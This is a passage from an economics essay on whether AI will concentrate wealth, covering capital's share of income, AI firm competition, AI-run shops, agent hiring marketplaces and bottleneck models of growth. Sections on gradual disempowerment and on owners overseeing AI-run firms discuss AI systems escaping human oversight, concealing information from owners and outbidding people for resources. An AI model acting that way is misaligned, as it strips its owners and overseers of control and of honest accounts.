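Countries could diverge in a similar way. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years. They had plenty of workers who lacked good equipment, so imported machines and methods raised output quickly, while rich countries had to wait for new inventions. Trammell and Patel follow the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in arguing that this catch-up growth ends once capital can readily replace labour.

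Suppose a rich country owns $200,000 of capital per person and a poor one owns $10,000. Today an investor may prefer to build a factory in the poor country because wages are lower there, and the factory then raises local wages. If robots staff the factory, the investor loses that reason to build there. Once people in both countries live off capital that earns the same rate of return, those in the rich country have 20 times the income, and the ratio stays the same as long as both countries save the same fraction of their income.

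Natural resources could help a few poor countries. American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil. But resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own a large share of those in developing countries, including about half in South Africa. Trammell pointed out in the later interview that if returns were very high, even small savings invested abroad would soon pay for a lot of consumption. Poor countries could then become much richer in absolute terms without catching up with rich ones. Imas was more hopeful that AI itself would spread. Mobile banking is more common in Nigeria than in Germany, and a country that could download a capable model might similarly skip stages of development.

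### A rising capital share and one that reaches 100%

Economist Brian Albrecht, who writes the newsletter Economic Forces, accepts in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that AI could push capital's share of income up to 70% or 80%, but he denies that it must reach 100%. He bases his argument on the supply of savings and the demand for capital.

Albrecht puts the return savers need to postpone consumption at 3–5% a year. Machines must also earn enough to cover depreciation, so capital accumulates only while its return before depreciation exceeds the sum of these two rates. When the elasticity of substitution is above 1, the return falls as capital accumulates, but never below a certain floor. If the floor is above that sum, capital can grow for ever and labour's share approaches zero. If it is below, accumulation eventually stops and labour keeps a share.

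The production function used earlier shows how much this matters. Let capital earn 40% of income at first, with an elasticity of 2 and an initial return of 20% before depreciation. When capital per worker has grown k-fold,

return = 8% + 12% ÷ √k

so the floor is 8%. The outcome depends on the return that savers need, including depreciation:

| Return needed | Capital per worker when accumulation stops | Capital share | Average wage |
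|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | × 9 | 67% | × 1.8 |
| 10% | × 36 | 80% | × 3 |
| 9% | × 144 | 89% | × 5.4 |
| 8% or less | It never stops | Approaches 100% | Grows without limit |

A capital share of 80% is thus possible under much weaker conditions than one of 100%, and it would still be enough for great inequality. If everyone earned the same wage and wealth were as unequal as it is in the United States now, that share would give a Gini coefficient of 0.60 for income, close to South Africa's record. Ownership of capital could also keep concentrating after the total amount stopped growing, because patient families could buy out impatient ones. Albrecht's argument doesn't rule this out, since it limits only how far labour's share falls.

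Albrecht treats perfect substitution as a separate way that labour could become worthless, however little capital there was. This is wrong, because a worker whom a robot can replace one for one still earns as much as the robot, as in Restrepo's model. With or without perfect substitution, labour becomes worthless only if the amount of machine work grows without limit.

His most original objection is that the rapid progress that would let machines replace people also makes last year's machines less valuable. A chip might lose 5% of its value a year to physical wear, and better chips could reduce its value by another 20–30%. If depreciation is 30% and savers need a 3% return, capital would have to earn at least 33% a year for ever. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that graphics chips lose 30% of their value a year. Economists had a similar dispute about Piketty's forecast in 2014,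 when Per Krusell and Tony Smith criticised it using a depreciation rate of 10% for the whole economy. Equitable Growth's *Department of “Huh?!”–I Don’t Understand More and More of Piketty’s Critics* objected that the true rate was 3% or 5% and that the difference was huge.

But machines become obsolete because new ones are cheaper or better, which also reduces how much a new machine must earn to be worth buying. At a required return of 33%, a machine that costs $100 must earn $33 a year. If its price falls by 30% a year, an identical machine costs less than $3 after ten years and has to earn only about 93 cents a year. As long as progress continues and a machine's work keeps some minimum value, new machines will eventually earn even this high return. If progress stops, machines lose value only through physical wear. Recent experience is also a reason not to assume that machines will lose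 value quickly. Patel observed in June 2026 that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although much better chips had appeared, because smarter models had made computing more valuable.

Albrecht's stronger point is that returns depend on what buyers will pay. The trillionth chip may be as fast as the first but worth almost nothing if people have run out of uses for it. Patel mentioned in the same interview that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen even though the number of transistors has risen perhaps a trillion-fold. New uses could reverse that decline, and Trammell expects them to. He compares economists who expect people to have enough of what machines make to a Mongolian in the distant past predicting that, once everyone has enough horses, yoghurt and yurts, all spending will go to singers.

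In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz dismisses this line of reply. He asks why anyone would study how easily capital substitutes for labour in a world where it has fully replaced labour. That assumes the point in dispute, because Albrecht is asking whether the economy ever reaches such a world and what happens on the way.

### Whether property would survive

Compounding is slow at ordinary returns. If the two families above both earned 8% and differed only in how much they saved, the ratio between their fortunes would take about 120 years to rise tenfold. At a 50% return, it would take 24 years. For the gap to grow that much in either case, the law must protect the same claims throughout enormous change. Patel has written about investors' descendants controlling galaxies, which would take far longer.

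In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that the property laws of 2025 would last if machines could do everything. He finds it odd to imagine such machines remaining under human control and subject to those laws. He considers it more realistic that people would lose control of them. If people kept control and everyone had plenty, he would expect ideas about property to change considerably.

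Mowshowitz agrees and lists what Trammell and Patel assume. People must survive, remain the main owners of capital and still be able to make sensible decisions about it, and governments must respect private claims of any size. He thinks the conclusion follows from these assumptions by simple arithmetic, but he doubts the assumptions, especially the one about human ownership. If the law allowed AI systems to own property, those instructed to maximise returns would come to own nearly everything. If it did not, AI systems would find it hard to do business at all. He also endorses an objection by Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, that people would lose their military as well as their economic usefulness, and would therefore lose their hold over the state.

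These replies undermine the prediction about who will be rich, but they give little reason to expect equality, since most people would have even less if AI systems or a small ruling group seized the capital. Trammell and Patel's argument is best read as assuming that courts, governments and human ownership continue more or less as they are. On that assumption, they conclude that only a steep, worldwide tax on capital could stop the spiral, though Albrecht thinks workers would end up paying much of such a tax.

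Thompson also asks whether inequality would matter if robots could satisfy every material wish. Mowshowitz answers that low prices don't help someone with no capital or wage, who would need transfers to survive. Such transfers would be cheap in such a rich world. Beyond that, he doesn't mind if others own galaxies, as long as they can't turn their wealth into political power, though he thinks people are often right to fear that they will. Patel, however, finds such inequality hard to justify even if everyone else lives very well.

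### Which firms would capture the gains

How concentrated the gains are among people depends partly on which companies earn them. In the interview with Patel, Imas compared electricity with social media. Electricity changed the whole economy, but most of the benefit went to the people and firms who used it, and power companies did not come to dominate society. Social media platforms, by contrast, kept much of the gain. Trammell and Patel think the electricity pattern has been more common historically. Railways, for example, enriched people who shipped goods more than they enriched railway owners.

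The cost of entering the industry favours concentration. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Few companies can spend at that rate. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service.

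Prices, by contrast, have fallen quickly. In a September 2026 study in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the cost of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that cost $1 in January would cost about 8 cents the following January. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

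Falling prices do not prove that competition is strong, because even a monopolist would usually cut its price if its costs fell 13-fold. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* explains that price cuts from competition end once prices approach cost, whereas cuts from better technology can continue.

Open-weight models are better evidence of competition. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it or sell access to it, and no seller can charge much more than it costs to run. A company with a closed model can charge a large premium only for what open models cannot yet do. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on tests with private questions,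 which suggests that public tests understate the gap. By any of these estimates, a leading company has less than a year to profit from a new ability before others can offer it cheaply. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* draws the same conclusion from the small lead of frontier models over those that run on a home computer, and expects companies to face pressure to keep improving their models or to sell better services around them.

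A short lead can still be profitable if a company keeps renewing it. According to Interconnects, closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so many customers pay for the best one even as open models improve. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will win repetitive work such as back-office automation, but that closed companies could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. The most popular model would then learn the most, which would widen its lead. Patel likewise thinks that models that learn on the job could produce runaway gains for whoever deploys them first.

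These companies spend most of the money they take in, so it does not yet look like monopoly profit. Epoch AI put revenue per employee at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI in May 2026, more than at any other large technology company. The companies need few workers, but they need a lot of computing. Their revenues were then running at tens of billions of dollars a year, and by the autumn Anthropic's spending on computing alone had reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion. This spending is income for chip makers and data centre owners. In August Epoch AI estimated that official statistics had understated American economic growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the country. So far, chips appear to be the scarce input, and their suppliers have more pricing power than companies that sell similar models.

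Data centre owners also have reason to worry about competition. If a one-gigawatt centre had to pay back its $38 billion cost within five years, it would need about $8.5 billion a year to cover that and its running costs. The cheaper AI work becomes, the more of it the centre must sell to reach that sum. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, identifies cheaper tokens as a threat to the whole investment boom. Demand has to grow about as fast as prices fall, otherwise customers will benefit at the investors' expense.

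Most of Trammell and Patel's argument would hold even under fierce competition. Competition removes a monopolist's extra profit, but capital still earns a return, and people who own more capital and save more of it still pull ahead. Conversely, as Trammell noted in June 2026, an AI company could be far ahead of its rivals and still have shareholders throughout the population. Competition among AI companies would slow the concentration of wealth mainly by shrinking the exceptional returns on early private stakes, which ordinary savers cannot buy.

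## The case that people will end up working for AI systems

Trammell and Patel's argument is about who would own the machines. People without much capital would still need an income, and a common prediction is that they will earn it by working for AI systems. Working for AI systems can mean three things, and each requires different conditions.

An AI system can manage people on behalf of a human owner if it does the job well enough to justify its cost and the law allows the owner to delegate the job to it. The owner pays the wages and keeps the profit.

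Some jobs supply things AI systems need, such as labelled photographs or wiring for a data centre. These jobs last as long as machines can't supply the same things more cheaply. The buyer is usually a company that develops or runs the systems. The work doesn't have to involve taking orders from software. For example, a doctor who grades a model's diagnoses may have a human boss.

In the most radical version, AI systems hold income and hire people for their own purposes. To do this, they would have to control property. A change in the law might let them own it, but control in practice would be enough. Suppose an AI system runs a company, other AI systems manage the funds that own its shares, and the people with savings in those funds never check what any of the systems do. People would still be the legal owners, but they would not decide how the money was spent. One test is whether some person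 can stop the payments and take the money back. If so, the AI system is still spending that person's money, even if it has wide discretion over how to spend it.

### Managers without hands

The argument that people will end up working for AI systems assumes that software will improve faster than robots. If AI systems learn to plan, negotiate and keep accounts long before robots can cheaply paint a wall or unload a van, planning will be abundant and the supply of human labor will limit how much gets done. An AI system with a physical task to complete would then have to find a person to do it.

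A shortage of manual workers would not guarantee good pay for all of them. Suppose a boiler engineer earns $80 an hour and an untrained worker earns $20. If software can use a phone camera to show the untrained worker which valve to turn, many more people can repair boilers. Cheaper repairs might bring in enough extra business to raise the untrained worker's pay to $30, but the engineer would then have to accept about $30 too.

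Software already does part of a manager's job. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes how search rankings and ratings shape which freelancers clients hire on online marketplaces such as Taskrabbit and Upwork. Many freelancers stay on these sites for months while job invitations dwindle. New European protections will soon take effect, but Wang asks whether workers and regulators will be able to see harmful decisions clearly enough to challenge them.

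Competition could push firms to delegate much more to AI systems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect that AI systems will become better and faster than people at decisions about investment, suppliers and stock, so firms that insist on close human oversight will fall behind. For example, two wholesalers might each make a profit of 3% of sales. One lets an AI system do its ordering, cuts its costs by 2% of sales and lowers its prices to match. The other has to match those prices, and its profit falls to 1%. Its managers may still prefer human judgement, but if their rival saved the same amount again and cut prices further, they would make a loss.

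Kulveit and colleagues add that a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay people at least the minimum wage, follow safety rules and make social security contributions, while few equivalent costs apply to AI systems. Even the expectation of automation can encourage it. If students expect AI to read medical scans, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals short of radiologists will have more reason to buy the AI.

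This argument assumes that AI managers make better decisions once the cost of their mistakes is included. Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up in San Francisco, has been testing this assumption with real businesses. It signed a three-year lease on a shop and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, with instructions to make a profit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours. According to Blooloop, it found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them when they finished. Andon Labs said Luna needed people because general-purpose robotics "isn't quite there yet". Luna also hired two full-time workers to run the shop (Fortune, 2026).

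In August 2026 the shop made headlines when Luna fired a worker for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had responded to the lateness with warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

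The shop had made sales by then but no profit. A visitor in September found no customers and a business losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the start-up behind it.

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), the lab gave an agent called Mona the lease, a budget and full authority over operations. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without human help. It was worse at buying food. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the lab's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café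 with no stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. The baristas began displaying Mona's odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

An AI agent can already recruit people and direct their work, and people will accept the job. The experiments provide much less evidence about competition. No rival has had to copy the shop or the café to survive, and Andon Labs can keep the shop open while it loses money. The lab formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay, so that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". At the café, the baristas supplied common sense as well as manual labor. Replacing a competent human manager with either agent would probably have lost the owner money, though managers built on better models may not make the same mistakes.

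### A marketplace where agents hire people

RentAHuman, which opened on 1 February 2026, tries to make such hiring routine. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, explains how the site works. A developer connects an AI agent, which either searches for people by location and hourly rate or posts a listing for people to apply to. The site holds the payment until the worker sends proof of the work, such as a photograph marked with the time and place.

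Far more people have signed up than the site has work for. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) counted the public listings in February, and *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) counted them at the end of May. The table combines these counts with Becher's figures for March and those on RentAHuman's homepage in early December.

| Date in 2026 | Registered workers | Work on offer | Work done |
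|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | 539,000 | 303 listings, with places for 12,049 workers | 37 listings marked completed; about 295 places filled |
| 11 March | Over 590,000 | 11,300 "bounties" | About 5,500 jobs, according to a co-founder |
| 31 May | Not counted | 779 listings, of which 404 were already cancelled | Not observed |
| Early December | Over 787,000 | Not stated | Not stated |

The March figure for work on offer probably counts places rather than listings, since one listing can ask for hundreds of workers. In February the homepage advertised 12,049 bounties, exactly the number of places in the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar found. Even counting places, there were about 45 registered workers for each one in February, and workers had filled only about 2% of them. Mehta and Deshkumar report that 97.4% of listings were at least partly filled, but they also count 168 of the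 303 as still open. If the co-founder's figure for March is right, workers had completed fewer than one job for every 100 people registered on the site.

Most of the jobs are small. In February the median listing paid $25 per worker, and more than a third paid under $10. Listings drew 50,953 applications in all, including 7,815 for a single listing. Becher reports that a *Wired* journalist who offered to work heard nothing from the agents, even after cutting his rate to $5 an hour. On this site, the supply of workers exceeds the paid work available, even though human labor may be scarce relative to the number of things AI systems could plan.

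People also create most of the demand. Alexander Liteplo, the site's founder, told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a worker who earned $70 by standing in central Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", but the person who wanted the sign held up was Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who was trying out the site.

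The exact share of listings posted by AI agents is hard to establish. In YeckehZaare's data, 676 of the 779 listings were labelled "human" and 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, but nobody had verified the labels, and they may hide a good deal of automation. In February, software had posted 99 of the 303 listings without using the website, and the site labelled all 99 as human. But a person can write a listing and let a program submit it, so posting through software does not prove that an agent acted alone. Depending on the measure, agents or other software posted between a tenth and a third of listings, and none of the counts identifies an agent that was spending money no person had given it.

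The listings labelled as coming from agents fit the idea that software needs people to do physical tasks. Three quarters of them asked for something physical, compared with 45% of those labelled human. YeckehZaare treats this difference only as a hypothesis to test, because the 72 agent-labelled listings came from 20 account names. The audit gives firmer evidence about what the listings asked for, and they often asked workers to give up some privacy. Across all 779 listings, 37% asked for photographs as proof, 31% asked workers to prove their identity, and 19% required repeated work, checks or availability.

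RentAHuman has since expanded beyond AI agents. Its homepage now invites anyone to post a task, with the option of choosing a worker through an AI agent. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, the start-up investor's online profile of the company, which it backs, lists a team of three and reports $20,000 of monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of the launch. The only subscription Becher mentions is a verified account for workers at $9.99 a month, so much of this early revenue may have come from people looking for work. Two smaller sites with the same idea have hardly any business. When YeckehZaare checked again in August, one had no open listings and the other had four.

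### Work that AI systems need

The projects that Y Combinator describes include an AI-managed laundromat and data collection for AI and robotics companies, such as recording people doing household chores so that robots can learn from them. People did this kind of work long before there were AI agents. Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in 2005, and more than 500,000 workers signed up at its height. They answered surveys, moderated content and labelled data for AI training. Kauffman, who relied on the site for full-time work after an illness, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that the tasks typically underpaid, although a few institutions followed fair-pay guidelines. Amazon set the site's closure for 30 September 2026, and Kauffman criticises the company for walking away.

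On these sites too, the number of people registered is a poor measure of how much work there is. Prolific recruits people for academic research and increasingly for AI training and evaluation. The investor-research firm Sacra reports that more than 200,000 active participants supplied over 8 million hours of work through it in 2025. That averages about 40 hours each for the year, and the total equals roughly 4,000 full-time jobs. Sacra puts the company's revenue at an annual rate of $350 million in April 2026 and credits the growth to AI customers. Corporate customers pay a 42.8% fee on top of what participants receive, so about 70 cents of each dollar they spend reaches the worker.

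Demand for AI trainers has been moving towards people with specialist knowledge. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, writers without enough work, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees in a harsh job market. If AI causes some of those layoffs, it increases the supply of expert trainers as well as the demand for them, and the added supply would hold down their pay.

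The strongest argument that this work will last is that AI companies always want their systems to learn something new. But once a model learns a lesson, every copy can use it. Suppose lawyers spend 1,000 paid hours correcting a model's reading of shipping contracts, and the model then reads such contracts for the whole industry. Those hours could replace a million hours of legal work, and the lawyers would have to find something else to teach. Total demand for human data can keep growing only if companies find new lessons as fast as models learn the old ones. Robots that learned from the household recordings would even end the shortage of hands on which much of RentAHuman's business depends. Liteplo, by contrast, expects AI to create demand for more human work.

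Building data centres seems to pay better, given the wage premiums that Lichtenberg reported, but most of the jobs will last only while companies keep adding capacity. Running a one-gigawatt data centre costs $0.9 billion a year. Even if all of that went on salaries of $100,000, it would pay for only 9,000 jobs, and some of it has to go on electricity.

### Who would buy the output

A familiar objection to all such scenarios is that nobody would be left to buy what the machines made. The investment research firm Citrini Research popularized this objection in February 2026. Each firm that replaces its workers saves their wages, but those workers had spent their wages on other firms' products, so large-scale automation could destroy the market for the goods it produces. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and most of it depends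 on pay.

The reply is that the money saved on wages becomes someone else's income, and that person can spend it. Imagine an economy that can produce 100. Workers earn 60 and spend it all, while owners earn 40, of which they consume 15 and invest 25. AI then cuts the wage bill to 20. What happens next depends on the owners:

| | Wages, all spent | Owners' consumption | Investment | Total sales | Owners' income |
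|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 15 | 25 | 100 | 40 |
| AI, owners spend as before | 20 | 15 | 25 | 60 | 40 |
| AI, owners spend more | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 | 80 |

In the middle row, firms can produce 100 but sell only 60. After paying 20 in wages they keep 40, the same as before, so owners as a group gain nothing from replacing their workers. This is the slump the objection predicts. In the bottom row, owners put most of their new income into machines, data centres and research. Firms sell everything they make, and the owners' income doubles.

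The economy could pass through the situation in the middle row before reaching the one in the bottom row. Firms can cut wages within months, but a data centre or power station takes longer to build, and households that lose their pay may stop repaying their loans. Central banks can encourage investment by lowering interest rates, and governments can spend more, but they may act too late or do too little. The objection is therefore a good reason to fear a recession during a fast transition, but it does not show that an economy with few wage-earners is impossible. The AI investment boom shows how much demand can come from companies that build capacity, although most of their investors presumably still expect paying customers eventually.

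### An economy run by and for machines

In a lecture on the economics of transformative AI, Korinek says that an economy does not need human demand and could be run by and for machines. Robots and server farms would produce more robots and server farms, and the only buyers would be the operators of other machines. He adds that people do not want this, but that no economic law prevents it.

Compound growth could shift an economy in that direction without anyone choosing it. Suppose there are two groups of 100 machines. Each machine makes enough in a year to build a fifth of another machine, and a quarter of that output goes to replacing its own wear. One group gives half its output to people and grows by 5% a year, while the other reinvests everything beyond replacement and grows by 15%.

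| Year | Machines that also supply people | Machines that only reinvest | What people receive | People's share of all output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 25% |
| 15 | 208 | 814 | 21 | 10% |
| 30 | 432 | 6,621 | 43 | 3% |

In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people receive four times as much after 30 years as they did at the start, yet almost everything the economy produces has nothing to do with them. People may stay rich through investments or government payments, and the usual statistics look excellent. Meanwhile, AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what to produce, until most activity consists of building computers and running calculations for "human-irrelevant goals". In a worse scenario, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop maintaining the supply chains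 that human life depends on.

The table assumes that somebody wants the second group of machines to reinvest forever. A human owner might, as Trammell thinks the most persistent savers do, but could also decide to spend the proceeds. The economy would stop serving human purposes altogether only if owners no longer wanted to redirect it or no longer could. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee, and that some may "effectively own themselves". They also expect people to have less power to steer the economy through strikes, boycotts and other means, because firms can replace strikers, and consumers will control a smaller share of spending.

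Owners can oversee a company without checking every decision, though. Shareholders often replace a chief executive without understanding most of what they did, because shareholders can see the profits and the law enforces their vote. The same power would protect the owners of an AI-run company as long as they received honest accounts and could find another manager they trusted. That protection would fail if every available AI system concealed the same things, or if AI systems also controlled the courts and police that enforce ownership. Competition among firms therefore wouldn't be enough to produce the most radical outcome, which would also require AI systems whose aims differ from their owners' and institutions that can no longer correct those systems.

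Existing cases fall well short of this. Andon Market's website calls the San Francisco shop "AI-owned" and attributes a quotation to "Luna, Owner", but Andon Labs holds the lease, supplied the money and employs the staff. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) describes a network on which software agents automatically settle small payments and build reputations without people. Such tools make it easier for agents to handle money, but they don't determine who owns it. An agent with a digital wallet passes the test of control only if the person who funded the wallet can no longer take the money back.

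It is also unclear whether an economy run for machines would hire many people. Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe an economy that no longer needs people, which is nearly the opposite of one in which everyone works for AI systems. Restrepo's model offers a way to reconcile the two. In the model, the compute that a worker frees is worth the same whether a human investor or an AI system owns it. AI systems might well employ everyone who wanted a job, even though they would lose very little if all those workers resigned.

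A shift in spending from people to AI systems would matter more to people whose work is valuable because a human does it. A diner may pay extra for a human waiter, but an AI system paying to have a component moved has no obvious reason to prefer a person to a cheaper machine. Demand for human company would make up less of the economy, and more workers would have to compete with machines on cost alone. If AI systems were also bidding for the land and energy used to produce food, a wage equal to the cost of the compute a person saved might not be enough to live on.

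## The case that bottlenecks will keep human work valuable

How much an AI system would have to pay a person depends on whether a machine could do the job instead. If the job had to be done and no machine could do it, the person could charge a lot. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls such jobs weak links. His usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. Jones and Tonetti (2026) turned the idea into a model of the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I*.

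In Jones and Tonetti's model, as in Restrepo's, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task. Different tasks, however, are poor substitutes for one another. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, so extra bookkeeping does little to make up for an unrepaired roof. Because this elasticity is below 1, any task that machines make plentiful loses income share to the scarce ones. The elasticity between capital and labour as a whole is higher than 0.3 because firms can also shift tasks from people to machines.

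The same reasoning applies within a job. Suppose a radiologist spends an hour on each patient, divided equally among four tasks, and charges $200. If software takes over three tasks at almost no cost, she can see four patients an hour. Even if her fee drops to $80, she earns $320 an hour, provided hospitals want enough extra scans to keep her busy. If software can then do the fourth task too, her fee falls to the price of the software. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that we should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

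### Free software and cheap computers

Suppose software became free and unlimited tomorrow and nothing else changed. If a group of tasks accounts for a fraction c of GDP, and the elasticity between tasks is s, making those tasks free multiplies output by

(1 ÷ (1 − c))^(s ÷ (1 − s))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is 1, so output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 2%. The other 98% of the work is as scarce as before, and it holds everything back. Jones and Tonetti also apply the formula to all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP:

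| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from free software | Gain from free cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The software figure covers only tasks that software already does. Better software would also take on new ones, and Jones and Tonetti find that most past growth came from machines taking on new tasks.

The cognitive example also shows that bottlenecks benefit only workers who can do the work that stays valuable. Suppose cognitive workers, physical workers and capital owners each receive a third of a GDP of 100. At an elasticity of 0.3, free cognitive work raises output to 119. Cognitive work then earns nothing, while physical workers and capital owners get almost 60 each. Physical workers earn nearly 80% more, but workers' total pay falls from 67 to 60. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would rise to 75. Office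 workers who lost their jobs could train as electricians or carers, but they would then push down pay in those trades.

Computers are the best historical example of a plentiful input that lost income share. Jones writes, in a passage that appears in Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), that a desk computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American growth stayed near 2% a year throughout. Computer owners' share of business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%.

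That share falls as computing gets cheaper and rises as computers are given new tasks. During the boom of the 1990s, new uses may have arrived faster than prices fell. Jones and Tonetti use official data released in December 2024, so their series misses most of the recent spending on AI data centres. A rise in the share since then would suggest that computers are taking over new tasks unusually fast, but it would not refute the model.

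### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti studied how much automation contributed to past growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that more capital and labour don't explain. They examined American private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture over almost the same period, and four other industries from 1987 to 2017.

Because official statistics do not record which tasks machines do, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in each decade, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". By the tool's estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

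When machines take over some tasks, people move into the others, which raises measured labour productivity even if nobody gets better at any task. At an elasticity of 0.3, this effect is 1.43 times the rate of automation, or 2.4% a year. Measured labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year, so people getting better at their tasks, and everything else apart from machines, together contributed about −0.1%. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year, so machines must account for 1.3 points. Since capital received 35% of income, machines must have improved at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did at theirs.

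| Industry | Human tasks taken over each year | Machines' lead over people, in points a year | Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

To explain why people hardly improved, Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be than one in 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer. This measure of improvement leaves out gains from better schooling, which official statistics already count separately.

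The last column comes from a thought experiment in which machines keep improving but take on no new tasks after 1950 (or after 1987, for the four industries with shorter records). Private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth, and capital's share of its income would have fallen to almost nothing instead of reaching 42% by 2023. This suggests that labour's share stayed stable for so long because better machines lowered capital's share while machines' takeover of new tasks raised it, and for most of the century the two effects roughly cancelled out. If AI sped up the takeover without improving machines at a matching pace, labour's share would fall.

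The estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. If the true rate of automation were half ChatGPT's figure, the machines' lead in private business would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and in software people would have improved faster than machines. An earlier version of the work also gave different numbers. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* summarises a February 2026 talk in which the lead was 5 points and automation explained about half of past growth.

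### Three futures

Jones and Tonetti project the future with a model in which part of output pays for research. New ideas improve machines quickly but people by only 0.5% a year. Machines then take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research, but the outcome depends on the hardest tasks.

If machines can eventually do everything, they can build more machines without people. Growth explodes and labour's share of income falls to zero, as Restrepo also concludes. If people must always do a few tasks (3% in the simulation), machine work becomes so plentiful that it earns nothing. Capital's share then falls to zero, and growth slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the baseline, the number of human tasks approaches zero but never reaches it. The remaining tasks become more valuable as their number falls, and capital's share settles at a little over a third.

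Jones and Tonetti modeled each future twice, once with machines improving at the pace of private business since 1950 and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

| Future | Labour's share in the end | Growth at the historical pace | Growth at the computer industry's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task | 0% | Explodes after about two centuries | Explodes before 2060 |
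| People always do some tasks | 100% | Rises for decades, then falls to 0.5% | Rises for decades, then falls to 0.5% |
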